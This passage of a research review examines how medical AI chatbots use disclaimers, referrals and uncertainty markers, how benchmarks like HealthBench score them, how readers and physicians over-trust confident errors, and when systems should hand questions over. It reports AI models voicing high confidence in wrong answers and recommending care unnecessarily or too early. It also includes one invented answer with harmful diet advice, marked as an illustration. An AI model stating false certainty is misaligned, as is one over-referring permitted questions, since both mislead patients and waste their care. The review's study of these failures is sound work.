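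For images, Sharma and colleagues report that the disclaimer rate fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but the 2025 figure does not fit their own detailed results. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave disclaimers for 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin images. The other three 2025 models gave few or none, so the average across all four is about 10%, which would still be a fall of almost half since 2023.

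The models also gave more disclaimers for worrying images, such as mammograms that strongly suggested cancer, than for normal ones. Models with higher diagnostic accuracy gave fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64). This correlation compares whole models, so it doesn't show that disclaimers disappeared only where they were less necessary. A more accurate model that drops its disclaimers drops them from its remaining wrong answers too.

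Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, at first seem to contradict this. They used 227 real questions from online medical consultations, written by patients who had undiagnosed symptoms and had not yet seen anyone in person. A doctor and a psychologist sorted the questions by urgency. In July 2025 the team put the questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3, and 97% of the 908 responses advised consulting a medical professional.

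All four models gave more pressing advice as the questions became more urgent. Only four of the 160 responses to high-urgency questions did not directly recommend seeking care. Unnecessary alarm was also fairly rare, with urgent referrals in 15 of the 308 responses to low-urgency questions. GPT-4o did most of the rating, and its agreement with two doctors was moderate to substantial, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the rating of any single response.

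The two studies differ mainly in what they counted:

| Sentence in the answer | Sharma and colleagues | Reis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm not a doctor." | Disclaimer | Level 2 of 5 |
| "See your doctor if it gets worse." | Not counted | Level 3 |
| "Make an appointment with your doctor." | Not counted | Level 4 |
| "Go to the emergency department now." | Not counted | Level 5 |
| "I'm not sure this dose is right for children." | Not counted | No level of its own |

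Both studies included Grok 3. It gave no disclaimers in the first, and 89% of its responses in the second told the patient to see a professional, sometimes urgently. These results are compatible because "make an appointment with your doctor" is referral advice and doesn't describe what the model is, as a disclaimer would. The questions also differed, and people describing undiagnosed symptoms probably need a referral more often than people searching for facts about a drug.

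Reis and colleagues recorded only the highest level in each response, so we can't tell from their results how many responses also contained a disclaimer. They also did not check whether the medical advice was accurate. Neither they nor Sharma and colleagues measured uncertainty markers, so a model's score in either study would have been much the same whether it hedged every doubtful dose or none. Sharma and colleagues leave hedging language and confidence scores to future work.

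For an audit in *BMJ Open*, researchers asked Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok 50 questions each in February 2025, on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. They rated 49.6% of the 250 responses as problematic and 19.6% as highly problematic, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. A response was problematic if it could plausibly lead a layperson to ineffective treatment or harm if followed without professional guidance.

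BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* reports that the chatbots answered with consistent confidence and few caveats or disclaimers. The only two refusals came from Meta AI, on questions about anabolic steroids and alternative cancer treatments. Neither summary of the study gives the number of caveats or separates disclaimers from doubts about particular statements. The researchers designed the questions to push the chatbots toward misinformation, so the share of problematic answers, about half, is probably higher than it would be in ordinary use. The confident wording is still a problem, because readers need some sign of doubt when a question steers a model toward a false answer.

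### What HealthBench scores

HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025, comes closer to measuring uncertainty markers. OpenAI and 262 doctors wrote 5,000 realistic health conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Each conversation has its own checklist, and a language model, GPT-4.1 in the original version, checks which items the answer meets. An item can be worth up to 10 points, and some carry a penalty. Responding under uncertainty is one of the test's seven themes. According to TechRound, accuracy is also judged partly on whether the answer acknowledges uncertainty.

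Suppose a checklist is used to grade answers to a patient who asks whether an antibiotic caused a new rash. An answer earns 10 points for telling the patient to get emergency help if their face swells or they struggle to breathe, 7 for asking which antibiotic it is, and 3 for saying that a description alone can't settle the cause. An answer that meets the first two items but says the antibiotic is definitely to blame gets 17 of 20 points, or 85%. Expressing doubt raises the score, but a model can do well without it unless the checklist also penalizes false certainty.

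The system card for GPT-6 Astra gives these scores, as OpenAI corrected them on September 22, 2026:

| Version of the test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| HealthBench Professional (clinicians' questions) | 60.5 | 64.7 |

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, also gives HealthBench Professional scores for competitors: 60.9 for Claude Fable 5, 58.1 for Claude Fable 5.1, 56.4 for Claude Opus 5 and 52.1 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI tested the Claude models itself. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on November 17, 2026, covers GPT-6 Astra's successor.

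None of the September scores measures the uncertainty theme alone, so a rise of 1.3 points on HealthBench could come from better expressions of doubt or from more accurate content with no change in the cautious wording. OpenAI also thinks the original test is close to the point where differences between leading models are mostly noise, and it recommends the Professional version for measuring further progress.

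The scores include an adjustment for length, because longer answers have more chances to meet checklist items. On HealthBench, every 500 characters beyond 2,000 lowers the score by 2.99 points, and shorter answers gain points at the same rate. If a developer added a 100-character sentence of doubt to every answer, the average score would fall by about 0.6 points before any credit for the new sentence. The adjustment rightly discourages boilerplate, but it also means that a justified expression of doubt raises the score only where the checklist has an item for it.

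### Wording the doubt

Three rules follow from these problems. A system should attach each doubt to the claim it concerns. It should say what is unknown and what would settle it, such as a blood test, the name of another medicine or a question for the pharmacist. It should give a number for its confidence only if the developer has checked that number against the right answers to similar questions. The evidence so far supports the reasons for these rules but does not show that readers act more safely when a system follows them.

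A mistake in Google's AI Overviews can serve as an example. One overview told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods, as Health Tech World's *Google’s AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals* (2026) describes. Specialists said this was the opposite of standard advice and could raise patients' risk of dying. A chatbot that made the same mistake might produce this invented answer:

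> "I'm an AI and can't give medical advice. People with pancreatic cancer should avoid high-fat foods, which are hard to digest. Choose lean meat, steamed vegetables and low-fat dairy products. Always consult your doctor before changing your diet."

It would count as having a disclaimer in Sharma and colleagues' study and direct referral advice in Reis and colleagues'. Yet the dangerous sentence stands in the middle without any mark of doubt. Suppose the system had sampled ten answers, and six said to limit fat while four said to keep eating it. Given that disagreement, it could answer:

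> "I'm not sure whether you should limit fat. Low-fat diets are common advice for gallstones, but many people with pancreatic cancer lose weight and need the calories. I also don't know how well you are digesting fat. Pale, oily stools would suggest a problem, and enzyme capsules may help. I'd hold off on cutting down on fat until you have asked your cancer team or a dietitian, and I'd let them know if you're losing weight."

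The answer now begins with the doubt, which concerns the one recommendation that could do harm. It states which fact is missing, what sign the patient can look for and who can settle the question. It also explains what to do in the meantime, since the patient may wait weeks for an appointment. The referral is useful too, because the patient knows what to ask.

The rewritten answer leaves out "I'm 60% sure that you should limit fat". Six of the ten samples gave that advice, but the 60% measures only their agreement, and here the majority was wrong. The model's own stated percentage may be no better, as GPT-6 Sol's overconfidence on MetaMedQA showed. If the developer has tested the score on similar questions about diet, the answer can include the result, for example "In our tests, about four in ten answers like this one were wrong."

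Without such a test, plain words are safer, but their meaning should be unmistakable. Zhou and colleagues found that people interpreted phrases between certainty and doubt very differently, and "I'm fairly confident" probably has that problem. "I'm not sure whether" is clearer. The system should not hedge statements it has good grounds for, because doubt on every line would hide the doubt that matters. If it had retrieved dietary guidance for pancreatic cancer and its samples all agreed with that guidance, the right answer would begin with an unhedged "Don't avoid fat".

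These rules depend on the signal behind them. If all ten samples had wrongly recommended a low-fat diet, the system would have expressed no doubt. The developer has to catch such a mistake another way, such as by comparing the advice with a trusted dietary guideline before the patient sees it.

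## What readers do with a confident error and with a stated doubt

Stating a doubt beside a dangerous sentence helps only if it changes what the reader does. The case for uncertainty markers depends on two assumptions, that confident wrong answers mislead people and that markers would make them warier of wrong answers without driving them away from correct ones. Experiments give fairly good evidence that wrong answers mislead people, but much weaker evidence that markers prevent this.

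### From a wrong answer to an injury

As with the severe errors in NOHARM, the chance that an answer injures someone is the product of four probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

P(injury) = P(wrong) × P(unnoticed) × P(acted on) × P(harm)

A more accurate model lowers P(wrong), and quick treatment lowers P(harm). A marker can change only the two probabilities between them, by getting the reader to look up the claim or wait before acting on it.

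In an invented example, a system gives 10,000 answers, of which 500 are wrong. If readers notice 20% of the errors, they miss 400. If a marker raises that share to 50%, they miss 250, and injuries fall by 37.5% as long as the other probabilities stay the same.

But the marker also affects how people read the 9,500 correct answers. If it appears on every answer and makes readers reject 5% of the correct ones, they lose 475 correct answers to catch 150 more errors. Ignoring a tip about vitamin D hardly matters, but doubting the advice to go to the emergency department can be as dangerous as an error, because the patient may stay at home.

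The trade-off improves if the marker appears mostly on wrong answers. Let *s* be the share of wrong answers that carry a marker and *f* the share of correct answers that do. With the same assumptions about readers:

extra errors noticed = 500 × s × 0.30 = 150s

correct answers rejected = 9,500 × f × 0.05 = 475f

*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) offers realistic values for models that hedge without being told to. The models it tested hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. The last row of the table adds an invented marker that separates them better:

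| Where the marker appears | Errors that pass | Correct answers rejected | Correct answers lost per extra error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 400 | 0 | – |
| On every answer | 250 | 475 | 3.2 |
| Where models hedge unprompted | 363 | 53 | 1.4 |
| On 60% of wrong and 20% of correct answers | 310 | 95 | 1.1 |

Unprompted hedges are of little use here because three-quarters of the errors come without one. In some subjects, hedges may be no better than chance at identifying errors. *MRI-Eval* (2026), a test of knowledge about MRI physics and scanner operation, found no reliable relationship between hedging and errors (AUROC of about 0.50).

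The table probably overstates how well a marker on every answer works. Its figures are based on the assumption that readers respond equally strongly to a marker however often they see it, but people tend to stop reading warnings that seldom matter.

### How often readers catch an error

The general public may notice fewer than the assumed 20% of errors. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, collected 150 questions and doctors' replies from HealthTap, an online health service, and had GPT-3 answer the same questions. Four physicians judged 44% of GPT-3's answers to be of low accuracy. The researchers then ran three experiments with 100 online participants each. Each participant read ten questions, each with a doctor's answer, an accurate GPT-3 answer or an inaccurate GPT-3 answer.

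Participants who had to guess whether a doctor or an AI had written an answer were right about half the time. In the second experiment, they rated the answers without knowing who had written them:

| Rating | Doctors' answers | Accurate GPT-3 answers | Inaccurate GPT-3 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

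Participants rejected 13% of the inaccurate AI answers as invalid, compared with 19% of doctors' answers. They gave the two about equal credit overall, and the differences between them in this table were not statistically significant, so the study does not show that people prefer bad AI advice to a doctor's.

Some of the "low accuracy" answers may have been vague rather than dangerous, though, because the category included answers that most of the physicians rated only "maybe" accurate. The participants were also imagining themselves as patients and had nothing at stake. Shekar and colleagues did not vary how confident the answers sounded. When asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin, GPT-3 replied that it might help but that this was "not guaranteed". The HealthTap doctor answered no. GPT-3's caution was about the result of the operation, so a reader could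 easily miss that surgery was the wrong treatment.

A November 2026 experiment on self-diagnosis, *What's the Difference?*, also found that people did not distinguish well between good and bad advice. The AI's recommendations influenced their decisions, but the accuracy of those recommendations did not. It made no difference whether the AI spoke in a human-like or a machine-like voice.

To show that a wrong answer misleads people, rather than merely failing to help them, an experiment needs a group with no AI. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I’m Not Sure, But*, included one. In September 2023 they gave 404 people in the United States eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources they liked. Some participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. The answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, with small edits, and were right for four questions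 and wrong for the other four. These are the participants' estimated accuracies:

| | No AI | Unmarked AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the AI got right | 77.9% | 88.5% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 64.7% | 33.0% |

A right answer from the AI raised participants' accuracy by 10.6 points, and a wrong one lowered it by 31.7. If these effects stayed the same at other error rates, the AI would have to be right on about 75% of questions for people to do as well with it as without it. Many current models exceed 75% on exam questions, so they might help people on average, but a wrong answer could still leave a reader worse off than with no AI.

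The wrong answers probably did so much damage because people who saw an AI answer checked other sources less often. Participants without AI said they based their answers on their own web search 92.9% of the time, versus 19.1% for those who saw unmarked AI answers.

### Automation bias among clinicians

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Researchers first described it in aviation and later found it among people using clinical decision-support tools. Time pressure and fatigue may make it worse, because checking takes effort and the machine's answer is already on the screen.

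The clearest estimate in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, comes from a study by Dratsch and colleagues. They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust in the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists categorized 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

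Qazi and colleagues tested whether training protects physicians from faulty text advice. Their trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included critical evaluation of its output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Half the physicians received unaltered recommendations. The other half received recommendations that contained deliberate errors for three of the six cases.

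Physicians with sound advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those with some faulty advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the leading diagnosis alone, the gap was 18.3 points. These are averages over six cases, only three of which had faulty advice. If those three accounted for the whole gap in reasoning scores, the loss averaged about 28 points per case. It may have been larger among physicians who read the advice, since only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

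This trial had no group without AI, so it cannot separate two possible causes of the gap. Faulty advice may have led physicians away from diagnoses they would have reached alone, and sound advice may have helped the other group reach diagnoses they would have missed. Kim and colleagues' experiment suggests that both happen, at least among laypeople. The trial also had no untrained physicians, so it shows that 20 hours of training did not remove automation bias, but it cannot show whether the training reduced that bias.

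### How much the confident wording adds

People can accept errors for reasons unrelated to tone. In Dratsch's study, a category given without any prose badly misled radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation bias worse, but notes that none of the studies it found tested this directly. A direct test would have to keep the answer the same and change only the wording.

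Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people in the United States to judge answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o to questions from general knowledge tests and trivia. Participants read a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, which they calculated from token probabilities.

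The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones reasonably well, with AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.78. The readers' estimates had AUROCs of only 0.59 to 0.60, so the signal in the models' confidence was mostly lost on readers. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also overestimated the models' accuracy.

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues prompted the models to write that they were "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure" of the same answer. Readers' confidence fell with each step down in stated certainty. Readers also trusted long explanations more than short ones, even though length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones (their AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a bare sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]"). Asking a chatbot for more detail may therefore make a wrong answer more convincing without making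 it easier to check.

The exact words used to express confidence greatly affect how often people rely on an answer. In the trivia experiment in *Relying on the Unreliable*, people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% of those that began "I'm pretty confident it's", though a developer might well treat the last two phrases as synonyms.

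Readers may not notice mild hedges. In *But it sounded confident*, a study of laypeople's reactions to medical chatbots, participants rated answers as confident whether the wording was assured or tentative. One tentative answer began "It's probably just eye strain or dehydration." A worried reader may well take in the reassurance and miss the "probably." In some scenarios, such as a child with a high fever, participants were less willing to follow the advice than its perceived confidence would suggest, seemingly because they judged the danger for themselves.

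### What happens when the answer states a doubt

Kim and colleagues also tested markers of doubt directly. One group saw first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", on half the AI's answers. Another saw general doubt, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The rest of each answer stayed the same. The researchers placed the markers at random, so doubt was no more common on wrong answers than on right ones.

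First-person doubt raised participants' overall accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%. General doubt raised it to 67.9%, but that increase was not statistically significant. Participants without AI did best, at 74.2%, so neither kind of doubt fully reversed the loss of accuracy from using the AI. The AI was wrong half the time, so this result is not a reason to avoid a more accurate system.

Within each group, the researchers compared answers that carried a marker with those that did not:

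| Wording | Participants' accuracy when the AI was wrong, unmarked → marked | Participants' accuracy when the AI was right, unmarked → marked |
|---|---|---|
| First person | 43.6% → 52.0% | 92.2% → 89.2% |
| General | 32.8% → 48.0% | 94.8% → 83.1% |

These figures allow a rough estimate of how selective a marker must be. First-person doubt gained 8.4 points on wrong answers and lost 3.0 on right ones. If *e* is the share of marked answers that are wrong, the marker breaks even when:

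8.4 × e = 3.0 × (1 − e), so e = 26%

By this estimate, a statement of general doubt makes readers more accurate overall only if more than 43% of the answers it is attached to are wrong. Putting "I'm not sure" on every answer from a system that is wrong 5% of the time would make its readers less accurate overall. A statement of doubt would help on the MetaMedQA answers for which GPT-6 Sol's stated confidence was 80% to 90%, because 59% of those were wrong.

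The threshold also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If following a wrong dose does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the break-even share for first-person doubt falls to about 3%. A product could then state its doubts much more readily about doses than about skin creams. These thresholds are rough because Kim and colleagues used just eight questions and treated the split between right and wrong answers as exploratory.

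Participants in the first-person group seem to have accepted fewer unmarked errors than those who never saw a marker, even though marking some answers might be expected to make the others look safer. When the AI gave an unmarked wrong answer, the first-person group got 43.6% right, compared with 33.0% in the group without markers. Seeing doubt stated on some answers may have made them warier of the AI in general. The group that saw general doubt showed no such benefit.

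Participants in the first-person group also said they had done their own web search more often for marked answers (34.1%) than for unmarked ones (23.0%). In both groups with markers, most participants took the doubt to mean that the system could not answer the question well. A few thought it was there to protect the company from liability, which would give them little reason to check the answer. First-person doubt also made people less willing to use the system again (2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25), which gives companies a commercial reason to leave it out.

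### Doubt helps people who can find a better answer

Steyvers and colleagues reanalyzed their data, keeping only the explanations whose wording matched the model's confidence, such as "not sure" when its confidence was low. With these explanations, readers' estimates of whether the model was right were better calibrated and more clearly distinguished right answers from wrong ones, but the readers' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate.

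The likely reason is that these readers had only their own knowledge and the model's explanation. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, and the model was right 39% of the time. Kim and colleagues' participants could search the web, and some did so when the system expressed doubt.

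If this explanation is correct, a marker on a medical answer should come with a quick way to settle the doubt, such as a link to the relevant section of the drug's label. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) gave participants medical questions and several displays of uncertainty. Many checked the AI's answers even when they saw no uncertainty information, perhaps because the checking tools were prominent on the screen. Some noticed that the AI's stated certainty did not match the quality of its answers and became less willing to rely on it.

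*Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) summarizes one study in which hedging made people less likely to accept an AI's answers but did not improve people's accuracy. Readers may have lowered their trust in right and wrong answers alike. The paper also cites Rechkemmer and Yin's finding that people's acceptance of an AI depends more on the accuracy they observe than on its stated confidence. Patients seldom observe that accuracy, because someone who takes a slightly wrong dose and recovers anyway does not find out that the answer was wrong.

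### A traffic light for physicians

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested markers on 72 physicians trained in AI. Each physician evaluated six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Unlike in the earlier trial, both groups received the same mix of sound and faulty advice.

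The treatment group also saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, shown to remind physicians that it makes mistakes. The second, displayed below the first, was a numeric rating and a red, orange or green light for each recommendation, based on the average confidence of three models from different companies. Lahore University of Management Sciences, which registered the trial, planned to show green only when the average was 100%, and to keep a safety warning on the screen even then.

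Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without them (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the most direct evidence that markers improve clinicians' reasoning, but the interval is wide and the true effect could be small. The gain also can't be compared directly with the 14-point loss in the earlier trial, because that trial compared faulty advice with sound advice and used different physicians and an older model.

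The trial's abstract gives a single average for all six cases, so it does not reveal what the cues did to physicians' use of correct advice. A gain of 7.6 points could mean the same improvement on every case. It could also mean a gain of 18.2 points on the three faulty recommendations and a loss of 3.0 on the three sound ones. In a clinic where only 5% of recommendations were faulty, that second pattern would lower the average score by about two points:

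0.05 × 18.2 − 0.95 × 3.0 = −1.9

Physicians might dismiss sound advice if it carries a marker of uncertainty. This is a concern because they sometimes ignore good recommendations even without a marker, as they appear to have done with GPT-5.4's recommendations in NOHARM.

The trial also cannot separate the effect of the reminder of past accuracy from that of the traffic light, because every physician in the treatment group saw both. If the reminder accounted for most of the benefit, a developer could avoid running three extra models. If the traffic light did, its success depends on whether those models detect the error. They may detect errors that researchers planted in a recommendation more easily than errors that models make on their own, since different models can make the same mistake. If the light turned green on a shared error, it could leave the physician more confident than having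 no light would.

### When users fail to benefit from a capable model

People can make bad decisions with a model that would have answered correctly on its own. Bean and colleagues tested this with 1,298 members of the public in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). Participants read one or more of ten medical scenarios and had to identify a relevant condition and choose a course of action, such as seeking urgent care. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or any source they liked.

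| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | under 44.2% |

People who used a model did no better on either task than those who used a source of their choice. Bean and colleagues attribute this to how users and models interact. For example, a user may leave out the decisive symptom or overlook the right condition in a list of possibilities.

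An uncertainty marker would do little about either problem. Confidence signals can miss a symptom the user never mentioned, and there is no error to mark when the user overlooks the right condition in the answer. The gap of at least 60 points on conditions is far larger than any effect of markers in the experiments above, although the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. For products that patients use directly, asking for missing information may prevent more harm than wording the answer more carefully.

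### From written cases to patients

All these experiments measured ratings, estimates or decisions about questions and cases that the researchers had chosen. No patient took a drug or stayed at home because of the answers, so the experiments provide no direct evidence about P(harm) and only limited evidence about whether people would act. A frightened person with real symptoms may check more carefully than someone paid to answer eight questions, but may also be more eager to believe a reassuring answer.

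Error rates in these experiments were also unusually high. The AI was wrong on half the questions in Kim and colleagues' study, and on half the cases for physicians who received faulty advice in both of Qazi's trials. Participants therefore had many chances to discover that the system was unreliable. If only one recommendation in 50 were wrong, they might check less and miss a larger share of the errors.

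Evidence from real clinics is scarce and inconclusive. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without help from a chatbot called PreA. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. The researchers take this as strong evidence that doctors did not simply adopt the chatbot's text. But the comparison did not test how doctors responded to known errors, and if a few had followed a dangerous suggestion, their notes would hardly have affected the overall result.

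A trial that measured injuries would have to be very large. If 10 in 10,000 users were harmed without markers and 7 in 10,000 with them, the trial would need about 150,000 people in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference. A trial that recorded whether users took a doubtful dose, called a pharmacist or went to an emergency department could be far smaller, because those actions are much more common than injuries. It would also show whether a marker changes what patients do, which ratings of written answers cannot.

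## Deciding when the system should answer, ask or hand over

When a system says it is unsure of an answer, the reader still has to decide whether to act on that answer, and many readers decide badly. A developer can instead have the system withhold doubtful answers and pass those questions to a person, such as a pharmacist. This takes up the pharmacist's time and makes the patient wait, so the developer needs a rule for when a handover is justified.

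### The threshold rule

Suppose a wrong answer costs C, a handover costs H and a right answer costs nothing. If p is the probability that the answer is right, then:

expected cost of answering = (1 − p) × C

expected cost of handing over = H

Answering is cheaper when (1 − p) × C is less than H, which rearranges to:

p > 1 − H/C

The threshold for answering depends only on how many times worse an error is than a handover, so H can be set to 1. If an error is 20 times as bad as a handover, the system should answer only when it is more than 95% likely to be right. If an error is 100 times as bad, the threshold is 99%. If it is twice as bad, as it might be for a question about when to take vitamin D, the threshold is 50%.

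Kalai and colleagues' exam threshold of *c*/(1 + *c*) is the same rule. On an exam that deducts *c* points for a wrong answer, a blank scores one point less than a right answer and a wrong answer scores 1 + *c* points less, so H is 1 and C is 1 + *c*. The "I don't know" option in RadLE 2.0 gives models a similar choice.

The values of C and H are judgments, and H is easy to underestimate. It includes the clinician's time, the delay, the chance that the clinician is also wrong and the chance that the patient gives up. H also varies between patients. If C is 100 and a pharmacist can answer in five minutes, H might be 1. If the patient would wait six weeks for an appointment, H might be 30, and the threshold falls from 99% to 70%.

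### When the confidence figure is wrong

The rule works only if p is accurate. Suppose the loss from a wrong answer (C) is 20, the loss from handing over (H) is 1, and the model's confidence (p) is 97%. The expected loss from answering appears to be 0.03 × 20 = 0.6, so the system answers. If such answers are correct only 80% of the time, the expected loss is 0.20 × 20 = 4, which is higher than the loss of 1 from handing over. Over 1,000 such questions, the system would make about 200 errors instead of the predicted 30.

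A stricter threshold doesn't help if right and wrong answers have the same confidence. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) asked chatbots to rate their confidence in each judgment of how urgently a patient needed care. Of 1,665 ratings, 95.6% were "high", including those for all 23 emergencies that the chatbots judged less urgent than they were. A system that handed over every case rated below "high" would not have handed over any of these 23.

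### Risk-coverage curves

To check whether a confidence score is good enough for this purpose, a developer can draw a risk-coverage curve. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. The developer sorts the answers to a set of test questions from most to least confident, then calculates the risk at each level of coverage. If the score is useful, the risk starts low and rises with coverage, but if it is useless, the curve is roughly flat.

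The "informative" model invented earlier got 63 of 70 questions right at 90% confidence and nine of 30 at 30%. These are its results under three policies, with H = 1:

| Policy | Coverage | Risk | Total cost if C = 5 | Total cost if C = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 100% | 28% | 140 | 560 |
| Answer only at 90% confidence | 70% | 10% | 65 | 170 |
| Hand over everything | 0% | – | 100 | 100 |

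If the penalty for an error is 5, the system should answer only the 70 questions it is confident about. At a penalty of 20, the confidence threshold for answering is 95%. None of the answers reaches that threshold, so the system should hand over every question.

The curve depends only on the order of the scores, so a developer can use it even when the stated percentages are wrong. But a cutoff chosen by average risk can let through answers that the system should hand over. Suppose a system answers 90 questions with 99% accuracy and ten more with 60% accuracy. Its overall error rate is 4.9%, which seems to meet a 95% threshold. Yet each of the last ten answers has an expected loss of 0.40 × 20 = 8, compared with 1 for handing the question over. The developer should also check the error rate of the least confident answers that the system still gives.

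### Asking for a missing fact

Sometimes confidence is low only because the user has left something out. Whether someone can take ibuprofen for back pain depends on their kidney function, whether they are pregnant and which other medicines they take. A chatbot can ask about all three in one sentence, which usually takes less effort than a handover.

Suppose "yes" is the right answer for 90% of the people who ask about ibuprofen, and C is 20. Answering at once has an expected cost of 2, and handing over costs 1. If asking costs 0.1 in time and effort, 90% of users report no problem and "yes" is then 99% likely to be right, and the other 10% go to a pharmacist, the expected cost is:

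0.1 + 0.9 × (0.01 × 20) + 0.1 × 1 = 0.38

The system should ask a question only if some possible answer would change what it does next. Each extra question also makes the user more likely to give up. A product with access to the user's medical records could look up some facts instead. OpenAI has announced a space in ChatGPT for sharing such records, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* (2026). But records can be out of date and may not include a recent pregnancy or an over-the-counter medicine.

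Models often fail to ask for missing information. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested 11 models on 269 patient messages, some of which left out facts needed to choose a level of care. GPT-5.5 classified the main action in each response as asking for information, self-care, non-urgent care or urgent care. The models asked for information in 19.0% of the cases where that was the right step. With a short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented, this rose to 33.5%. The most common mistake was recommending a non-urgent appointment too early.

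These figures probably understate how often the responses contained a question. In one example, ChatGPT told a dizzy user to sit down, listed more than a dozen reasons to call 911, and put its questions at the end. Such a response may count as another action even though it contains the right questions, and a dizzy reader may never reach them. The test also cut responses off at 300 tokens, which may have removed some late questions. GPT-5.5, one of the tested models, also helped write the cases and classify the responses. Two human reviewers agreed with its classifications on 95% and 85% of a sample of 120. Most messages were about symptoms, so models may ask more or less often when a question about a dose omits kidney function.

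The short instruction also changed which errors the models made:

| Model | Failed to recommend needed care, without → with instruction | Recommended care unnecessarily or too early, without → with instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.2% → 17.8% | 61.8% → 35.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.8% → 4.8% | 34.1% → 48.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 23.3% → 5.5% | 43.1% → 56.9% |
| Gemini Pro | 78.8% → 63.7% | 6.5% → 14.6% |

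Claude Haiku 4.5 had the best overall score with the instruction, but that score weights both kinds of error equally. It missed about 18 more patients who needed care than GPT-5.5 did, and made about 27 fewer unnecessary or early recommendations. GPT-5.5 is the better choice if missing a patient is more than 1.5 times (27/18) as harmful as an unnecessary or early recommendation, which it usually is.

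### The ChatGPT Health test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on January 7, 2026. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing whether it sent people to the right level of care (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) calls their study the first independent safety evaluation of the product.

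The researchers wrote 30 scenarios in two versions, one with symptoms and history only and one that added findings such as laboratory results and vital signs. They made 16 variants of each version by changing the patient's race and gender, whether someone had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care. This produced 960 responses. Three physicians set the right level of urgency from clinical guidelines. Half of the 60 descriptions had a single right level, and these are the results for them:

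| Right advice | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

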